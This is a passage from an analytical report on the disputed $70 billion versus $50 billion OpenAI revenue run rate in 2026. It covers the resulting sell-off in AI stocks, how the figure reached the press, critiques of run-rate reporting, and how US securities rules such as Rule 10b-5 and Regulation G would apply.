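| SoftBank | Down more than 6% in early Tokyo trading on 9 October | Tokyo closed before US trading began |
| Nasdaq Composite index | Down 1.3% | Down 2.4% |
| Anthropic | Not yet listed | Up 4.1% |

The October figures for the three US companies come from Wheatley, and the figure for SoftBank from 凤凰网's *日本股市跳水，芯片巨头集体走低* (2026). SoftBank's shares are sensitive to OpenAI's valuation because it has invested $64.6 billion and owns about 13% of the company, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026). If OpenAI were worth $400 billion less, SoftBank's stake would lose about $52 billion. But the shares also move with the technology sector. On 20 November,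 during a broad decline in Asian technology stocks, they fell by as much as 16.6%, more than twice their early fall on 9 October.

Investors had other bad news on 8 October. Oil rose 3.6% after reports that the US was considering large-scale military action against Iran, and yields on US government bonds were close to their highest in years, according to Kiplinger's *OpenAI Revenue Woes Weigh on Tech Stocks*. High yields tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, because investors can earn more from safe bonds. But yields eased slightly that day, and the Dow Jones index, which contains fewer technology companies, rose 0.1%. The Nasdaq had opened lower, but Wheatley reports that its decline accelerated after the FT's story appeared. The timing of the decline and the kinds of stocks that fell both suggest that the story caused much of the fall in AI shares.

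December is harder to interpret, especially for Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced hostile questions in the Senate the day before about the diversion of its chips to China, and Semafor reported that the company would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. A jobs report that morning also showed that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add more than 80,000. The report probably hurt AI shares less than the headlines suggest. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) noted during morning trading that most US stocks were rising, and fear of a recession would have pulled them down too.

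The other companies' falls give a rough idea of how much of Nvidia's drop was specific to Nvidia. Oracle and CoreWeave fell 1.5 to 2 times as far in December as in October. AMD, a rival chipmaker that fell 3.9% in October, lost 8% in December, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). If Nvidia had followed the same pattern, it would have fallen 4.4% to 6%. The remaining two or three percentage points may reflect the hearing and the late filing, although some of that news could have hurt AMD too.

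Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that Oracle's 9.5% drop took its shares to their lowest level in more than three years. The market had begun to weaken well before that, and the Nasdaq lost about 9% from the close on 8 October to the close on 3 December. OpenAI's target valuation fell 11% between October and December, so a general fall in technology shares, rather than the revenue correction, could account for most of the reduction.

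### Warning or overreaction

After the October report, Hof (2026), in *OpenAI revenue falls short, models play hopscotch and Trump cracks down*, noted that investors were still putting money into almost every AI company, so he would not say that an AI bubble had burst. But he thought the falls had given investors "a little taste" of it. He thought they were growing more wary, and wondered whether the affair would put an end to ARR. 鲍 was more concerned about what customers were buying. Falling token prices should encourage people to use more tokens, so lower revenue than expected cast doubt on the demand that data-center builders were counting on.

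Shareholders who had read the $70 billion as OpenAI's own revenue were right to lower their estimate of demand in October, because the September report did not indicate that the figure was gross. A fall of 1.3% in an index close to its record high was a fairly mild response. The best argument that investors overreacted is that OpenAI had not lost any customers. A Chinese report republished by 凤凰网 attributed the gap between the two figures mainly to accounting and said there was no $20 billion shortfall in OpenAI's business, and Kiplinger pointed out that $50 billion was still impressive growth from 2025. That argument works for investors who had understood the $70 billion as a gross figure.

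The December news was worse because the company had stopped growing. Luke Lango, a technology analyst who spoke to Kiplinger, called it "arguably the worst news we've seen since the sell-off started" and said it challenged the assumption that demand for AI grows exponentially. But he thought demand had probably shifted rather than collapsed, because Anthropic's revenue was still growing well. Anthropic's investors evidently agreed, since its shares closed at a record on the day the rest of the sector fell, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen vor dem Wochenende* (2026).

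A shift from OpenAI to Anthropic would explain Oracle's fall, since Oracle's contract is with OpenAI. It explains the falls of about 8% in AMD and Broadcom less well, because Anthropic's customers need computing power too. AMD and Broadcom shareholders may have feared that total spending on AI would slow, or that OpenAI would order less hardware before anyone else could order more. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, may also have made the swings larger. A trader quoted by trend.at said that the rally earlier in the week had come partly from short sellers buying back shares, and that investors had never been convinced the sell-off was over.

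## Judge who gave out the figure and which rules bind them

No named person has taken responsibility for the $70 billion figure, and nearly every account of its origin relies on unnamed people. The FT reported the main exception, which counts against OpenAI: the company itself had described the $70 billion as "net" revenue when the newspaper asked about it in September. US law forbade OpenAI to deceive anyone buying its shares, but the rules that require listed companies to define such figures did not yet cover what it told investors.

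### How the figure reached print

The Information's source said one investor estimated the figure from the 70% growth rate that Sarah Friar had given for the third quarter. Reuters reported, in a version KSL published, that OpenAI itself indicated the figure at an investor event. Neither account gives a date or identifies who was present.

Whoever made the calculation was probably working from incomplete sales data. Mills published her exclusive on the morning of 29 September, before the month and the quarter ended. If Friar had spoken by then, her 70% was partly a projection. OpenAI's later presentation gave 77%, which would fit with the company updating a preliminary figure after the quarter closed.

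Mills compared the $70 billion with Anthropic's $65 billion without saying whether either figure counted partners' sales in full. Her own outlet had warned on 3 September that the two companies counted these sales differently. A reader who remembered the warning would have taken the $70 billion as net, like OpenAI's earlier figures, and assumed that the gross figure was higher still. If investors had already adjusted the $70 billion to include partners' sales in full, not saying so made OpenAI look even stronger than the adjustment alone did.

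The figure lost more of its context as it spread. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) covered the fundraising on 1 October, and one version of the headline called the $70 billion just "revenue". A week later, Wheatley wrote that the press had widely reported the $68 billion version two months earlier, but the figure published then was $40 billion.

### What each account rests on

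| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI put its September run rate near $50 billion | Documents cited by the FT, and unnamed sources at several other outlets |
| OpenAI called the $70 billion "net" in September | The FT's own exchange with the company |
| OpenAI indicated almost $70 billion to investors | Reuters, which does not identify the event |
| The $70 billion did not come from OpenAI | One unnamed source, who spoke to CNN |
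| One investor estimated it from a growth rate | One unnamed source, who spoke to The Information |
| Investors wanted a comparison with Anthropic | Unnamed sources at the FT, Reuters, CNBC and Axios |

Four outlets reported the last claim, more than reported any other, but one or two people may have briefed them all. The FT described its source as close to OpenAI, and the other three outlets did not name theirs. Hürriyet Daily News described the explanation given to CNBC as an "apparent pushback" against the FT's story.

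Reuters and CNN contradict each other less than they seem to. CNN's source was familiar with the documents, and could have been right about them without knowing what someone said at an event. The Irish Times also attributed the earlier indication to OpenAI, but its wording is so close to Reuters' that it may not be a separate confirmation.

The FT's exchange with OpenAI is better evidence than any of these accounts, because the newspaper was reporting what the company had told it directly. *Annualized Enron Rate* (Zitron, 2026) quotes the passage. The passage doesn't identify who spoke for OpenAI and gives only the word "net" from them, so several explanations remain possible. A spokesperson may have mislabeled a gross figure, or may have been describing how OpenAI normally reports revenue without checking this number. "Net" may also have been an honest description of a figure that nobody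 had grossed up but someone had miscalculated, as in Pei Pei's account of a misapplied growth rate.

### Did the press drop a qualifier?

OpenAI's investors had good reason to want an adjusted figure because they were negotiating a price while Anthropic prepared to list its shares. Mills reported in October that both companies' methods comply with GAAP. Converting a figure from one method to the other was therefore not improper. On this view, the investors knew that the $70 billion was a gross figure, and somebody dropped the qualifier when repeating the number to a reporter. That is easy to believe, since people remember a round number better than the accounting basis behind it.

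But no published account shows that a reporter received the qualifier. Mills wrote in October that the figure was an attempt to "gross up" revenue, without saying whether her September sources had told her so. If they hadn't, she had no qualifier to drop. The "net" description is even harder to reconcile with the view that reporters dropped the qualifier, since the FT apparently asked the right question and got a misleading answer.

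An investor would also have struggled to gross up the figure without help, because the calculation needs the amount customers spent through partners in September. OpenAI and its partners would know that amount, but an ordinary investor wouldn't. Either someone with access to the sales data supplied it, or the investor guessed, perhaps from the figures circulating in the spring. If OpenAI supplied the data, it helped produce the $70 billion figure even if an investor did the addition.

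Lowering Anthropic's figure would have been easier. According to the Reuters story, Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of its sales through them, and those sales made up about half of its revenue last year. Deducting the partners' cut lowers Anthropic's total by about 8%, within the range Axios' source gave. July's $65 billion becomes about $60 billion, which an investor can compare directly with OpenAI's $50 billion. The investors may not have known the 16% in September, but somebody chose, of the two possible adjustments, the one that made OpenAI look level with Anthropic.

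### Did OpenAI let the figure stand?

Nine days passed between the Axios exclusive and the FT's correction. During that time, OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion from investors, and news outlets were printing the $70 billion figure beside its $1.4 trillion target. OpenAI knew about the figure because the FT had asked about it, and could have told the newspaper that it was too high or that it counted partners' sales in full. According to The Information, the company did not dispute the earlier reports, and it gave Bloomberg and Reuters no comment after the correction.

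OpenAI has reasonable answers to some of this. Companies often refuse to discuss leaked figures because correcting a wrong number reveals the right one. US law also restricts publicity that might stir up demand for shares before a listing, so lawyers usually advise companies in OpenAI's position to say little. These reasons explain a refusal to comment better than they explain the word "net". OpenAI had also published a run rate for its advertising business on 31 August, so it was not avoiding the subject entirely.

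OpenAI's best defense is that it gave investors the lower figure itself. Wheatley reports, citing an anonymous source, that company officials provided the $50 billion figure in an investor presentation. If everyone negotiating the round had that presentation before agreeing to a price, the press reports misled the public but not the investors.

The published reports don't establish when investors received the presentation. The FT's documents gave a figure for the end of September, so OpenAI could not have finalized it before the quarter closed. By 1 October the $1.4 trillion price was already in the news, so some investors may have discussed the price when the only September figure they had heard was $70 billion. OpenAI's conduct looks much worse if it left them with that impression than if they received the presentation within a day or two.

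### Should reporters print an undefined run rate?

An undefined run rate can be wrong by billions of dollars even when everyone who repeats it is honest. Reporters could therefore refuse to print one until a source explains which days it covers and how it treats partners' sales.

Such a rule would have a drawback, however, because without leaks the public would have known almost nothing about OpenAI's sales while its investors knew a good deal. The rule also might not have prevented this error. A reporter who asked OpenAI for the definition could have printed "$70 billion, net", which would have been more wrong than "$70 billion" alone.

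It is better to print the figure and tell readers what the reporter couldn't establish. Mills did this for OpenAI's expenses in her September article, and she could have done the same for partners' sales in one more sentence. On 8 October, Reuters warned that analysts consider run rates sometimes misleading. That warning would have been more useful before the figure fell by $20 billion.

### Zitron's criticism

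In his essay of 13 October, Ed Zitron calls run rates "stupid, made up numbers" that exist to enrich investors, and says journalists failed by popularizing them. He argues that the figures are valuable only to the company and its backers, partly because a company can always pick its best period.

His strongest evidence is the FT passage about the "net" figure, which undermines the claim that the press alone was at fault. He is also right that Anthropic gave investors its $65 billion figure without publicly defining it. The 28-day formula came from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

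His evidence about Anthropic's choice of period is weaker. He quotes Irrational Analysis, an investment newsletter, which claims that two run rates for July were circulating. One used the usual 28 days. Investors with large stakes in Anthropic allegedly preferred the other, which multiplied sales on 31 July by 365. The newsletter's author admits not remembering either number.

If the $65 billion came from that single day, Anthropic took in $178 million on 31 July. Its accounts show $16.96 billion for the whole third quarter, an average of $184 million a day. The day was therefore slightly below average, and using it would not have exaggerated the company's sales over the summer.

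Zitron also compares the 16% that Amazon and Google take from Anthropic with the "roughly 20%" that Microsoft takes from OpenAI. These are different kinds of payment. Microsoft's equivalent of the 16% is the 80% it kept on Azure sales under the old agreement. A reader who relied on Zitron's comparison would conclude that counting partners' sales in full could hardly matter for OpenAI.

The $50 billion figure is consistent with the $10 billion OpenAI recorded for the quarter, so calling it made up is unfair. Run rates can also reveal bad news. The first sign that OpenAI had stopped growing was a run rate that hadn't changed by the end of November, weeks before the accounts for that quarter were available.

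The title refers to Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and losses. The comparison is apt in one respect, because Enron counted the full value of many energy trades as revenue, not just its margin, which helped it report about $100 billion in 2000. But Enron's deception was in accounts it filed with the regulator. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 matched the $13 billion already reported, and no published report suggests that the $70 billion ever entered its books.

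### Fraud law covers private shares

Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, forbids anyone to make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in a private company. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule also forbids leaving out a fact if the omission makes a statement misleading. In 2021 the US securities regulator, the SEC, sued Manish Lachwani, the former chief executive of the private software company HeadSpin, accusing him of inflating its key financial metrics to raise money at a valuation of more than $1 billion. He later pleaded guilty to criminal fraud charges.

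A 40% overstatement of annualized revenue would almost certainly be material. But the SEC or a plaintiff also has to show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or, in most courts, was reckless about it, so an honest mistake does not break the rule. The outcome for OpenAI would depend on which account of the $70 billion is true.

| What OpenAI did | Likely position under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|
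| Gave a correct growth rate that an investor misapplied | No violation, since the wrong figure was the investor's |
| Presented $70 billion, clearly labeled as including partners' sales in full | Probably no violation, especially if investors also saw the $50 billion |
| Presented $70 billion as its own revenue | A violation if the speaker knew it was wrong or was reckless |
| Told the FT that a gross figure was net | A false statement, but liability depends on intent and a connection to share sales |

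OpenAI's silence after 29 September is harder to challenge. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the rule's provision on misleading statements, although a half-truth can. Companies generally have no duty to correct a rumor they didn't start, and declining to comment is usually safe. Calling the figure "net" is a statement, so the exact words of that exchange matter legally as well as journalistically.

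The rule also applies to investors. A shareholder who knowingly spread an inflated estimate while selling OpenAI shares would be committing fraud, whatever the company had said.

Few people could easily sue over the September figure. Buyers in the funding round would have trouble proving that they relied on $70 billion if they saw $50 billion in OpenAI's documents. Someone who bought shares from an employee or early investor between 29 September and 8 October might have a better case, but would have to prove personal reliance on the number, because courts presume reliance only for shares that trade in an efficient public market. Shareholders of Nvidia or Oracle would probably have no claim against OpenAI, because a federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2022 that investors can't sue a company over statements about itself if they bought a different company's shares. The SEC does not have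 to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money.

Congress protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they include proper warnings. This protection doesn't extend to companies that have yet to list, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's forecast of $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI would still not be liable just for missing its target. An investor would have to show something worse, for example that the company didn't believe the forecast or already knew in October that sales had stalled.

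### What a listing would have changed

Stricter rules apply once a company starts reporting to the public. Regulation FD stops it from giving important information to selected investors without also publishing it. Under Regulation G, a company that publishes a financial measure outside GAAP must show the closest GAAP figure beside it and explain in numbers how the two differ. In documents filed with the SEC, Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K also requires the company to make the GAAP figure at least as prominent and explain why the other measure is useful.

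None of these rules governed what OpenAI told investors in September 2026. It had confidentially submitted draft listing documents in June, and SEC staff review such drafts against the filing rules, but submitting a draft does not make a company's private presentations subject to Regulation G or Regulation FD.

Many companies treat ARR as an operating metric, like a subscriber count, and the rules for non-GAAP measures don't cover those. In guidance from January 2020, the SEC said it expects companies that use such metrics in their filings to define them clearly and explain how they calculate them, why they are useful to investors and how managers use them. A company that changes its method should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affected the result.

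That guidance would have covered most of what was missing from OpenAI's figures if it had applied. Readers would have learned from a definition how many days of sales the run rate used and how it treated partners' sales. September's $50 billion may also have left out the former Azure revenue that August's $40 billion included. If so, the growth between the two figures was larger than it looked, and the guidance would have required OpenAI to consider disclosing the change.

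Labeling the $70 billion as gross might not have been enough for a listed company. In December 2022 the SEC's staff gave presenting revenue gross when GAAP requires net as an example of a measure that could mislead investors. OpenAI could probably have published the same total under a name that nobody would mistake for revenue, such as customer spending. Uber similarly reports "gross bookings", which include the money that goes to drivers, separately from its revenue.

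These rules bind companies and people acting for them. They would not have stopped an investor from misapplying a growth rate or a reporter from printing the result. But the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq expect listed companies to respond quickly when a rumor or leak moves their shares. If OpenAI had been listed on 29 September and the Axios story had made its shares jump, the exchange would probably have called that day to ask for a public statement.
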